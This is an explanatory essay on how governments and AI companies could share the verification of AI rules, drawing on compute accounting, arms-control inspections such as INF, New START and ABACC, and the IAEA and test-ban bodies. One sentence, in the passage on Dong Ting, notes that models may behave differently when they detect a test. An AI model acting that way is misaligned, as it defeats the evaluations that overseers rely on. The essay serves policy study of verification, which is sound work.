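# Sharing the verification of AI rules among governments and AI companies

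## What verifying AI rules involves, and which parts can be shared

Verifying AI rules means checking whether the companies and governments that accepted a rule on advanced AI are keeping it. The rule may be in a treaty, a national law or a company's public pledge. It may limit the computing power used to train a model, require safety tests before release, or forbid certain uses. The field is young. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) found only a handful of papers on it from 2023 to 2025, while nuclear inspectors have had decades to refine their methods. Governments have begun to make promises that would need checking. The United States and China agreed on a dialogue about AI risks and an incident channel (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Their presidents later agreed to keep humans in charge of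 military AI, though according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how that will work.

Verification is any process by which one party gains evidence that another is keeping an agreed rule. The prover is the party trying to show that it complies, such as a company or a state, and the verifier is the party or parties judging whether it does. Both terms come from computer security, and neither implies honesty. The prover in Baker and colleagues' scheme, for example, may be trying to prove something false. A state often holds both roles, since it has to show its own compliance while checking everyone else's. Companies are in a similar position. *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025), a post from the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that firms under a rule want the same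 rule to bind their rivals.

Compute means the specialized chips that AI training and use require, and the calculations done on them. Most proposals start from compute because chips are physical objects that people can count, which is hardly true of data or algorithms. Chip production is also concentrated in a few firms. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC alone fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips need.

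### One data center, last quarter

Suppose two rival governments have agreed on a limit for training runs, the long calculations that produce AI models. A company in one country owns a data center with 10,000 Nvidia H100s, an AI chip that researchers often use for comparisons. The claim to verify is that no training run above the limit took place at this data center last quarter. The company is the prover toward its home government, which is in turn the prover toward the rival because it signed the agreement and has to answer for the firms on its territory.

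How hard a rule is to verify depends first on the limit it sets. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared cap total training compute, at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps chips perform). An H100 performs roughly 10^15 of these a second at its peak, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, the whole site would perform about 4 × 10^18 a second, or 3 × 10^25 in a quarter. It would pass 10^24 in three days and 10^25 in a month, but it would need almost eight years to reach 10^27, so there would be nothing to check at this site under the loosest limit.

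The same arithmetic can be used to check compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which the company keeps a register of what its chips did and the verifier confirms the entries. The company then argues that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden run. It would have to account for about two-thirds of the quarter's chip time if the limit were 10^25 FLOP, and 97 percent if it were 10^24. At the lower limit, modest errors in the register could hide a violation.

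Accounting for chips matters so much because the prover has to show that something is not happening. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford group's main report on the subject, observe that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, while proving that it lacks one may take a great deal of evidence of different kinds. A finite stock of chips makes the problem smaller, because the more chips the prover can tie to permitted work, the fewer are left for anything else.

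### Why a promise is too little and full access too much

The home government has reason to doubt the company, and the rival has reason to doubt both. A run above the limit might give the company a better model than its competitors have, and the home government might gain from ignoring the violation. Harack and colleagues therefore plan for what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that departs from the procedure whenever others could not catch it. This distrust also hurts an honest party trying to prove its compliance, because others cannot tell its promise from a dishonest one. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) says verification could widen the scope for cooperation between the two countries by giving each more confidence that the other is keeping its commitments.

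An inspector with full access to a site could copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), read the training code, and find out what the home government's military runs there. The openness that would demonstrate compliance also makes the inspected party less secure, which Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. This tradeoff has damaged earlier verification regimes. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers, who could use the knowledge to attack him. From outside, guarding a secret of that kind looks much like hiding a violation. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, partly because inspectors would have had to examine the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including its trade secrets.

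The verifier also has reasons to keep its tests secret. *AI Verification* (Harack et al., 2026) points out that a test for dangerous knowledge about biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and that a prover who sees the questions beforehand can prepare a model to pass them. But secret tests also put the prover at risk. In the paper's hypothetical example, a verifier checks whether a model recognizes a particular camouflage pattern and thereby learns about a weakness in the other side's military.

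How severe the tradeoff is depends on the kind of access. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a person in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. An inspector who walks through a data center therefore learns few of the company's secrets, but also very little about what the chips were doing. Tools that could show what the chips were doing need access to code and data, which contain the secrets. Harack therefore puts his hope in software. Human inspectors remember what they see, but both sides can read a program in advance and confirm that it passes on only the agreed result. He cites a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) and the AI company Anthropic ran jointly inspected code on data that each side kept private. He thinks this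 kind of technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it against a great power that tried hard to break it.

### Kinds of evidence, and who collects it

Inspectors can visit the data center, count chips and install cameras. Chip records show who bought which chips and where they should be; *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) adds a location check that times a chip's responses to trusted servers. Power meters show how heavily the site is being used. Testers can examine a model's abilities, or rerun part of a declared job and compare results. Employees can report violations or answer questions in interviews. Harack and colleagues sort these methods into four groups: what states find out on their own, functions built into the chips, devices placed elsewhere in the data center, and people. Baker and colleagues list six "layers" of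 evidence: security features in chips, taps on the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews, and national intelligence. They think each layer, in its full form, could verify compliance without the others, and they treat satellite images as a supplement.

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations, but only three would rerun declared work. Some methods are much closer to ready than others. Whistleblower programs need little new technology, though they depend on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that the parties being verified could get around the chip-based methods and the attached devices until engineers have made substantial progress on them.

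Evidence also differs in how the verifier gets it. In direct verification, the verifier examines the sites, machines or records itself, as when inspectors from the rival government or an international body enter the data center. In indirect verification, the verifier relies on an intermediary, usually a national regulator, and checks the intermediary. The home government's regulator would inspect the company, and the rival government would study how well the regulator does its job. Harack and colleagues expect verifiers to prefer direct verification because it gives them more reliable information, and provers to prefer indirect verification because it lets them protect their most valuable secrets.

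Unilateral verification means checking without the other side's cooperation, using satellites, intelligence or open sources. It was once enough for some treaties, such as the naval agreements of the early twentieth century, which needed no inspectors because governments thought it infeasible to hide a naval buildup. For AI, it can provide only part of the evidence needed. The data center in the example draws about 10 megawatts and has large cooling equipment, which puts it near the limit of what satellites can reliably find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one image classifier found every facility above that size in its sample and missed every one below it. Even a perfect image of the roof would not show whether the chips inside trained one very large model or answered customers' questions.

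### Six tasks

Much of the technical literature leaves open who should do this work. Baker and colleagues set aside the choice of organizations, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave others to work out who runs the regime, what triggers a response and how signatories settle disputes. These questions are easier to handle once the work is divided into six parts: setting the rule, declaring activity, gathering evidence, securing the equipment, judging, and responding. Each part gives a different kind of power to a party that controls it alone.

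Setting the rule means deciding what the limit is, which chips it covers and how to count. A government that did this alone could set the limit just above its own largest run and just below its rival's. The counting method can matter as much as the limit. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out one large run together, so a rule that counts each site separately would allow the large runs it was meant to stop. The rule also needs revising, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, and whoever controls the revisions can loosen or tighten the limit to suit their own plans.

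The prover does most of the declaring, because at the outset only it knows what its chips did. Baker and colleagues distinguish false declarations, such as listing a forbidden run as ordinary customer service, from incomplete ones that omit the run. A cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes a record in advance without revealing it, would at least expose later changes to it. Harack and colleagues point out that a prover could also overwhelm the verifier with declarations too numerous and complicated to check, and they suggest that agreements limit both their number and their complexity.

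Gathering evidence is the task that gives a verifier a chance to steal. The rival government's technicians, if left alone with the company's servers, could take the model weights. The company's own technicians could forge the readings or record only the weeks when nothing suspicious happened. But the people who gather the evidence do not have to interpret it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method of recording the traffic in and out of a group of AI chips. This method produces raw evidence, which someone else must still check for accuracy and compliance.

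Securing the equipment means protecting the chips, meters, cameras and test computers from tampering. This is less visible than inspection but possibly more important. Harack and colleagues assume that a competent state with unrestricted physical access to a machine can defeat any control built into it. The home government could falsify the meters' readings if it alone guards them in the data center, and the rival could hide a listening device in the meters if it alone builds them. One proposed solution is a data center under neutral control that both prover and verifier inspect and monitor.

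Judging turns evidence into a verdict, and a sole judge can accuse selectively or excuse a friend. The evidence will seldom settle the matter alone. Harack and colleagues ask how worried a verifier should be if a flawless system covers 80 percent of the prover's hardware and nobody sees the rest, and answer that it depends on the political purpose of the agreement. A sole judge could therefore demand near-certainty in one case and accept a suspicion in the next. A second reason to share judging is acceptance. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that an attestation (a signed digital statement about, say, which code ran) is only as useful as the authority that verifies it. A national regulator acting alone gains little from an attestation, while states that agree on a shared authority can rely on each other's attestations.

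Responding covers everything that follows a suspicion. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues list steps of rising severity, from a request for clarification through a focused investigation and more intrusive checks to a temporary pause of the chips or a partial penalty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* calls for a follow-up investigation whenever there is reason to suspect a violation, and for enforcement once investigators confirm it. A party that controls the response alone can stall until the violation no longer matters, or shut down a competitor's data center on a pretext. This risk is greater when the device that monitors a chip can also switch it off. For such cases, Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties approve any enforcement action.

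### Three ways to share a task

Every party can do the task separately. For example, the home government and the rival would each install a power meter at the data center and compare the readings. Harack and colleagues calculate how such parallel checks reduce the chance of cheating undetected. If a cheater has a 20 percent chance of defeating one check and a 5 percent chance of defeating another, the chance of defeating both is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1 percent. That holds only if the checks are independent. Two meters from the same factory may share a flaw, and someone who can bribe one guard may be able to bribe both. Duplication also makes secrets harder to protect, since each additional verifier could leak what it learns.

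Alternatively, each party takes a different task. The home government's regulator could gather the evidence at the data center while an international panel judges it. This limits what any one party can steal or distort, because the panel never touches the company's servers and the regulator doesn't decide the case. But it provides no backup if one party does its task badly. Baker and colleagues reason that a regime's chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its least reliable part, because a sensible cheat will look for that part. The same reasoning applies to divided tasks. If the regulator passes on forged readings, even an impartial panel will reach the wrong verdict.

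Alternatively, the parties can share control so that none can act without the others. For example, opening the company's training records might require two keys, one held by each government. The general form is a k-of-n rule, under which an action needs approval from at least k of n keyholders or voters. Joint control protects well against theft and rash accusations, but poorly against delay. Harack and colleagues note that when every keyholder must agree, each one has a veto. A home government that wanted to protect the company could withhold its key until the quarter's records were gone. Setting k below n means no single keyholder has a veto, but it requires more than two keyholders, and the two governments would have to agree on who the others are.

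## Rival governments checking each other directly

Two governments that distrust each other can each send inspectors to the other's sites. In the data center example, the rival's inspectors would visit the 10,000 H100s while the home government's inspectors visited a comparable site in the rival's country. The governments would not need a neutral party or a shared verdict, because each would draw its own conclusions from what its inspectors saw.

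A government that recruits and trains its own inspectors has little reason to doubt their loyalty. If the other side turns them away, it can immediately retaliate by turning away the other side's inspectors. Direct inspection also brings only one foreign government near each side's secrets, whereas an international team might include nationals of a dozen countries. When an interviewer asked whether the United States would consider pausing frontier AI development, US Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, which quotes him, calls this problem the assurance dilemma. Sending its own inspectors is the most direct way for a government to resolve it.

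### Missile inspectors at the gate

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF treaty in December 1987. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and by June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Inspectors could watch the destruction and visit the emptied bases. New production was harder to rule out. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20, went on assembling the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile. The first stages of the two missiles looked much alike, so a canister leaving the plant could have held either one.

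The two governments solved this with resident inspectors. Up to 30 Americans lived at Votkinsk, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors lived near a plant in Magna, Utah, where the company Hercules had made rocket motors for a banned American missile. They watched the gates around the clock. When a vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile left Votkinsk, the Americans could measure it and X-ray part of the canister, and eight times a year they could have a canister opened. They had no right to walk through the workshops. In March 1990 the Soviets sent several missiles out without letting the Americans scan them, and the two governments settled the dispute by negotiating how the Americans would use the scanner. A later treaty, START I, kept the Americans at Votkinsk until 2009. *If you can't trust then verify*, a blog post on AI verification, takes these two decades as evidence that adversaries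 can keep a treaty without trust.

The INF treaty also allowed each side to make short-notice visits to the other's declared sites: 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five, then 10 a year for five, or 185 in all. Inspectors named the site only after landing, and the hosts then had nine hours to get them there. These inspection rights expired in 2001, although the treaty had no end date. When the United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile, it could no longer send inspectors to check, and it left the treaty in August 2019.

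New START, in force from February 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It relied on visits alone, 18 a year for each side. Ten could go to bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and eight to places that held only undeployed equipment. At a missile base, a visit went roughly as follows:

1. The inspectors landed and named the base, which then had to stop moving the missiles and launchers that the treaty covered.
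2. Officers at the base told them how many warheads each deployed missile carried.
3. The inspectors picked one missile.
4. The hosts exposed its front end, with covers over the warheads to hide their design, and the inspectors counted.

A false declaration about any missile therefore risked exposure, and the inspectors learned almost nothing about how the warheads worked. The two countries carried out 328 inspections and sent each other more than 25,000 notifications about the location and status of their weapons.

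Russia and the United States paused the inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, arguing that sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its own inspectors from working in the United States on equal terms. The United States declared Russia in breach in January 2023. The next month President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation and tied the decision to Western support for Ukraine. The United States retaliated by withholding its data and notifications and revoking the visas of Russian inspectors. Both governments said they would stay within the treaty's limits, but neither could send inspectors to check any longer. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

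Reciprocity kept either side from monitoring the other for long without being monitored itself. But the power to stop cooperating deters only a party that still wants the cooperation, and by then Russia cared more about the war than about inspecting American silos, so reciprocity didn't bring it back.

### Neighbors inspecting each other's plants

Brazil and Argentina checked each other through a joint body. Both had built uranium enrichment plants outside international inspection, and each worried about what the other might do with the enriched uranium. They began in 1986 with a protocol on sharing information about nuclear accidents, and each president then visited the other country's sensitive plants. In July 1991 the two governments agreed to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, known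 as ABACC. It remains the only safeguards agency that two countries run together.

Each country's nuclear authority keeps accounts of the material at its plants and reports them to ABACC. The agency then sends inspectors from a roster of roughly a hundred, about half from each country. The national authorities lend it these inspectors for each mission. Brazilians inspect Argentine plants, and vice versa. The inspectors measure the material, compare it with the accounts, and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. A commission with two members from each country supervises the agency.

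This arrangement satisfied Brazil and Argentina, but other countries could suspect that the two were covering for each other. So in December 1991 the two countries and ABACC signed a four-party agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN system's nuclear inspectorate. It came into force in 1994. ABACC and the IAEA coordinate their inspections to avoid duplicating work, but each must reach its own conclusions. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

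Secrecy complicated inspections here too. In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant to hide their design, and the IAEA agreed to check the plant without seeing the machines in full.

ABACC has outlasted New START's inspections, but it had an easier job. Neither Argentina nor Brazil had nuclear weapons, their governments were already ending the rivalry, and the inspectors came from two small groups of specialists who got to know each other. The United States and China have none of these advantages in AI. ABACC's staffing rule, which has inspections done by the people with the most reason to find a violation, would carry over more easily.

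### A gate for data

Inspectors can check for missiles at a factory gate because missiles are large and have to leave by road or rail. A data center mostly sends out data, which an inspector at the door would not see. *If you can't trust then verify* describes Naci Cankaya's proposal to put the checkpoint on the fiber-optic cable instead. Each side would rely on its own computers, which keeps the principle of the missile treaties. According to the post, American and Russian negotiators never agreed on a chip that both could trust, even after decades of talks.

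An optical splitter, a piece of glass with no electronics, would divide the light leaving the data center so that the company and the rival government each get an identical copy of every answer the AI system sends out. The rest of the procedure runs like this:

1. The rival's computer at the site turns each answer into a hash, one form of cryptographic commitment. The company calculates the same hash itself, confirms that the rival's message contains no hidden data, and forwards it to the rival government.
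2. The company stores the users' prompts for an agreed period and supplies a list with a rough description of each.
3. The rival chooses answers to audit, thousands of them a day, at random or on suspicion.
4. The company sends the prompt and the model weights for each chosen answer into a sealed room at the site. The rival's computer and the company's own computer repeat the calculation there and compare the result with the stored hash. The rival's computer may also examine the content, for example for weapons instructions.
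5. Only a signed verdict leaves the room, after the company has checked that it contains nothing else.

The number of audits needed depends on how much cheating the parties want to rule out, not on the size of the data center. If a share *p* of the traffic breaks the rules, the chance that *n* random audits all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*pn*). This falls to 5 percent when *pn* is about 3, so after *n* clean audits the rival can be 95 percent confident that less than 3/*n* of the traffic breaks the rules. This limit is 1 percent after 300 audits and 0.03 percent after 10,000. The calculation assumes that audits detect every violation in the traffic they sample, which is reasonable for false records but optimistic for judgments about content.

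The scheme fits a rule about use better than the training limit in the example, because one percent of the traffic isn't the same as one percent of the chips' working time, and a training run may calculate for weeks without sending anything out. To audit such a run, the parties might have to use the whole data center to repeat it from its last saved state. The post suggests that newer training methods, which split the work among groups of machines that seldom communicate, could let the rival recheck one group at a time, though the machines would also have to reproduce their calculations exactly. It describes the whole design as early, with engineering still to do, and leaves the handling of a failed audit to the treaty, which might have a neutral third computer examine the evidence or inspectors visit in person.

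Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on such questions together. Shih and colleagues, twelve authors from China, the United States, Britain and elsewhere, published their paper through the Safe AI Forum on November 24, 2026. They draw on past cooperation to ask what the two countries could verify, and they start by turning a broad goal into a concrete claim that someone can check, a step that diplomats tend to skip. "No dangerous training" would have to become something like the claim about the 10,000 H100s. The paper then presents oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. At the example site, these might correspond to inspectors who examine the records, cryptographic evidence of what the chips calculated, and monitoring equipment in the building. The missile treaties relied heavily on oversight because missiles could not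 supply cryptographic evidence.

Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust, since each would worry that a tool the other developed alone was rigged. They do not recommend a ready system. The mechanisms differ in maturity, and finding acceptable ones will take more research, testing, and talks with public authorities and the AI industry.

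In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, goes further in some respects. She calls it a mistake to rebuild trust first and cooperate afterwards, since Cold War rivals agreed to arms control without waiting for trust. She wants third parties to run safety tests that others can repeat, and systems to keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Cryptography could prove facts about those records to outsiders without revealing weights or data. She also acknowledges that arms control is an imperfect guide, because models change fast and may behave differently when they detect a test. Checks therefore have to be continuous, independent and jointly designed.

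Official Chinese statements are vaguer. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American institute that favors strict international limits on AI, quotes President Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". In a 2023 initiative, the foreign ministry supported discussions at the UN about an international institution for AI. No Chinese official quoted in the collection offers to admit American inspectors.

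### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Xi and President Donald Trump met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. Xi had already agreed with President Joe Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

According to the Chinese account reported in Zhu's *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (2026), the US and Chinese governments agreed in Beijing in May to hold a dialogue on AI. Trump was less definite. He told reporters that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails" and, when asked which ones, said standard ones (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi*, 2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* found it telling that Beijing had announced the dialogue as a formal result while Washington had issued no parallel statement.

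In Washington in September, both governments published terms this time, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints them together. They match almost word for word, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text has "AI". The governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to establish a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.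 They also planned to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

Trump said that he and Xi had agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The day after the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the understanding on military AI, saying that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

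None of the published terms includes verification. Neither government has to declare its chips or training runs, admit an inspector, or answer the other's questions. The incident channel comes closest, but the side that had the incident decides whether to report it, so the channel can prevent misunderstandings and still be useless for catching violations. The exchange on testing methods could help more, because governments that test models in similar ways could later compare results. The pledge on military AI would be harder to check than a training limit, because an outsider would have to know how an army makes its decisions.

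Verification might still start with the dialogue. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use it to prepare verification measures and to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. There is also a political reason to expect two-party checks before global ones. Stan reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said international dialogue must not drift toward global governance. Reciprocal inspection would require no global authority, so his objection doesn't rule it out, though he did not endorse it.

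### The companies that would open their doors

Hercules had Soviet inspectors at its gate because the US government had promised them access under the INF treaty. AI companies would likewise be inspected under an agreement between two governments. They could not easily let the inspectors in on their own initiative. US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. China's Data Security Law bars organizations from handing data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Each government would probably have to change or waive some of its own rules before the first visit.

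But three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne. These restrictions are compatible with inspections in principle, because an inspector wouldn't need to run anything on the chips. However, the same officials who consider rented chips a danger would have to approve a Chinese team's visit to an American data center.

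The companies' main fear is theft. *If you can't trust then verify* bases its design on the assumption that nobody will risk losing models or data, and Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, mention accusations of AI theft among the sources of mistrust between the two countries. A visiting team from a country with rival AI firms might also learn commercially valuable information without stealing a file, such as how a company connects its chips or how many it keeps for research. The Votkinsk solution, in which inspectors examined what came out and stayed away from the production line, would protect much of this information. It would protect less if the rule concerned training, because the evidence is in the production process.

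Many people who work at these companies want such tools to exist. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on July 28, 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. IFP puts the number of employees behind the call at more than 1,300. They asked for the ability to coordinate internationally, which is a smaller commitment than a company agreeing to have Chinese inspectors at its own site. Chinese firms would also have to admit American inspectors.

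### Third states and unequal sides

A treaty between two countries does not bind a third. The INF treaty barred the United States and Russia from having missiles that China was free to build, and Trump gave this as one of his reasons when he announced in 2018 that he would leave the treaty. AI computing is easier to move than a missile force. If American and Chinese inspectors visited only sites in each other's countries, a company could rent chips in a third country and train its models there. This is already a concern, since the new US restrictions cover overseas data centers. The two governments could extend the rule to their companies' activities abroad, but their inspectors would still need permission from the country where the chips are.

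The checks at home would also require help from some third states. A count of chips depends on records from their makers, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, whose factories use machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) therefore propose a coalition that the United States and China would lead but others would join, with verification at its center because the parties don't trust each other. The objection is thus strong if the regime stays at two members, but much weaker if it only starts with two. A wider agreement without these two would leave out the countries that matter most, a point made in the title of ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). ABACC shows how two parties can satisfy outsiders later, by letting an international body check the same plants and reach its own conclusions.

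Inequality between the two sides is the harder problem. New START could give both sides 18 visits because their arsenals were about the same size. Suppose one country has 60 large data centers, the other has 20, and each side may make ten visits a year. The average site would be inspected every six years in the larger country and every two years in the smaller one. Quotas proportional to the number of sites would even this out, but the larger country would then have to admit three times as many visits as it made. Unequal stocks were manageable under the INF treaty because both sides were going to zero, so the Soviet Union could destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States and both would end up with none. A ban on some kind of training could work the same way. A cap would be more contentious, since it might stop the leader's next model while leaving the follower room to catch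 up.

The country that is behind would also learn more from seeing the other's methods, so the leader will want narrower checks. Bessent says that Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind and that American labs must keep their lead, which suggests that Washington would push for such limits. Expertise is uneven too. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes technical research on frontier AI safety as well established in the United States and relatively new in China. If American specialists wrote most of the tests, Beijing would have grounds to repeat Dong's complaint that an evaluation system built around US companies' closed models cannot be separated from those companies' interests.

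Retaliation also becomes less reliable when one side has less to lose. A government that learns little from its own visits, or has good intelligence without them, loses little by ending the exchange. The leader might end it once its spies could see enough, or the follower once it had caught up. Governments could reduce this risk by tying inspections to something both want for longer, such as access to chips or trade, though a trade dispute could then end the inspections too.

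## A single international verification agency

Governments could also found one standing agency to inspect all of them. A hundred governments would need 4,950 arrangements to check each other in pairs, but only 100 with an agency. An agency can also work where diplomacy makes direct dealings awkward. Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, belongs to neither the UN nor the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors to its nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests something similar for AI.

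A shared staff would also make better use of scarce expertise. Few people can both read training code and tell whether someone has opened a sealed server, and most governments could never hire enough of them. Inspectors who visit many countries would also learn what an ordinary data center looks like, so they should notice an unusual one sooner.

An agency gives small states some protection against accusations that only a great power could otherwise check. In March 2003, for example, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear program in Iraq, so governments that doubted the American case for war did not have to rely on Iraq's word alone.

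### How the IAEA divides its power

Most proposals for an AI agency start from the IAEA, which has operated since 1957. It monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures that Scher and colleagues cite. Different people gather the evidence, judge it and respond to it:

1. Inspectors, who work for the agency, compare the nuclear material a country has declared with what they find. They look for both false and incomplete declarations, as Baker and colleagues note. A country may turn down individual inspectors.
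2. The inspectors report to the Director General, who heads the staff and tells the Board of Governors what the agency could and could not confirm. The Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the approval of the General Conference, where every member has a vote.
3. The Board, made up of 35 member governments, decides whether the country has broken its obligations. A simple majority is enough. The outgoing Board fills 13 seats, mainly with the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22.
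4. The Board reports a violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

All members pay on a scale based on their UN contributions. The United States covers about a quarter of the regular budget, which is more than €400 million. Over a third of that budget goes to verification. Some members also make voluntary payments.

Inspectors therefore can't find a country in violation, and Board members can't alter the measurements. The arrangement works less well for hidden sites. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared facilities while the country ran a secret weapons program elsewhere. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that intelligence agencies and whistleblowers helped uncover the program in 1991. Since 1997 countries have been able to sign an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors access to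 more places, but the agency still needs tips from governments that can spy.

### Sensors without a judge

The nuclear test ban organization in Vienna collects evidence and leaves governments to judge it. Its 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions but is not yet in force, because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so or have withdrawn their ratification. These nine include the United States, China and Russia. A preparatory commission runs the monitoring system in the meantime.

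The plan provides for 170 seismic stations, 11 stations that detect sound in the oceans, 60 that detect very low-frequency sound in the air and 80 that sample the air for radioactive material, plus 16 laboratories. About 90% of these facilities are working. The stations send their readings to a data center in Vienna, where computers calculate when and where each event happened and analysts correct the results. Every member state can get the raw data and the analysts' bulletins. Under the treaty, the states themselves make the final judgment about what an event was.

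North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, was small, but seismic stations around the world recorded it within minutes. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon consistent with a release from the test site. The organization passed its findings to governments, which decided for themselves whether the event was a nuclear test. A country with no satellites or seismologists abroad received the same readings as the United States.

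An agency that judges compliance, as the IAEA does, can give its members one answer and start a common response, but this also gives countries reason to try to influence its votes. If the agency only supplies evidence, an accused country has no vote to win. However, each government can then interpret the evidence to suit itself, and a government without specialists may not be able to interpret it at all.

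The test ban model is also hard to copy for AI. A nuclear explosion can be detected from other countries, but a training run has to be measured from inside or very near the data center. Seismic readings are harmless to share, while raw data from a data center could reveal a company's methods to every member. The agency would therefore have to send out processed results, such as "the chip count matches the declaration". Members would have to trust that processing, and the agency would be doing some of the judging that the test ban model leaves to them.

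IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities offer nothing equivalent to count or measure, so an "IAEA for AI" might copy the institution without the measurements that make it credible. Proposals based on compute only partly solve this problem, because inspectors can't tell what chips were used for by counting them.

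### A draft treaty led by the United States and China

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published the most detailed plan for an AI agency. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be done safely. Their draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for runs above 10^22. The example data center with 10,000 H100s would need approval for any run longer than about 42 minutes. Within 120 days, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection.

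An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its only initial members are the United States and China, though they could admit others. The Council sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints a Director-General, whom it can also dismiss, for a four-year term that is renewable once. The Director-General runs the Coalition Technical Body, whose divisions track chips, check their use, control research and collect information, among other tasks. The Council's members fund the regular budget. The Council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions.

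The technical body coordinates the checks, but the two leading countries also take part directly. Before a run above 10^22 FLOP starts, an American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve it in writing. During operation, the technical body may use cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared work. If it can't establish what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off.

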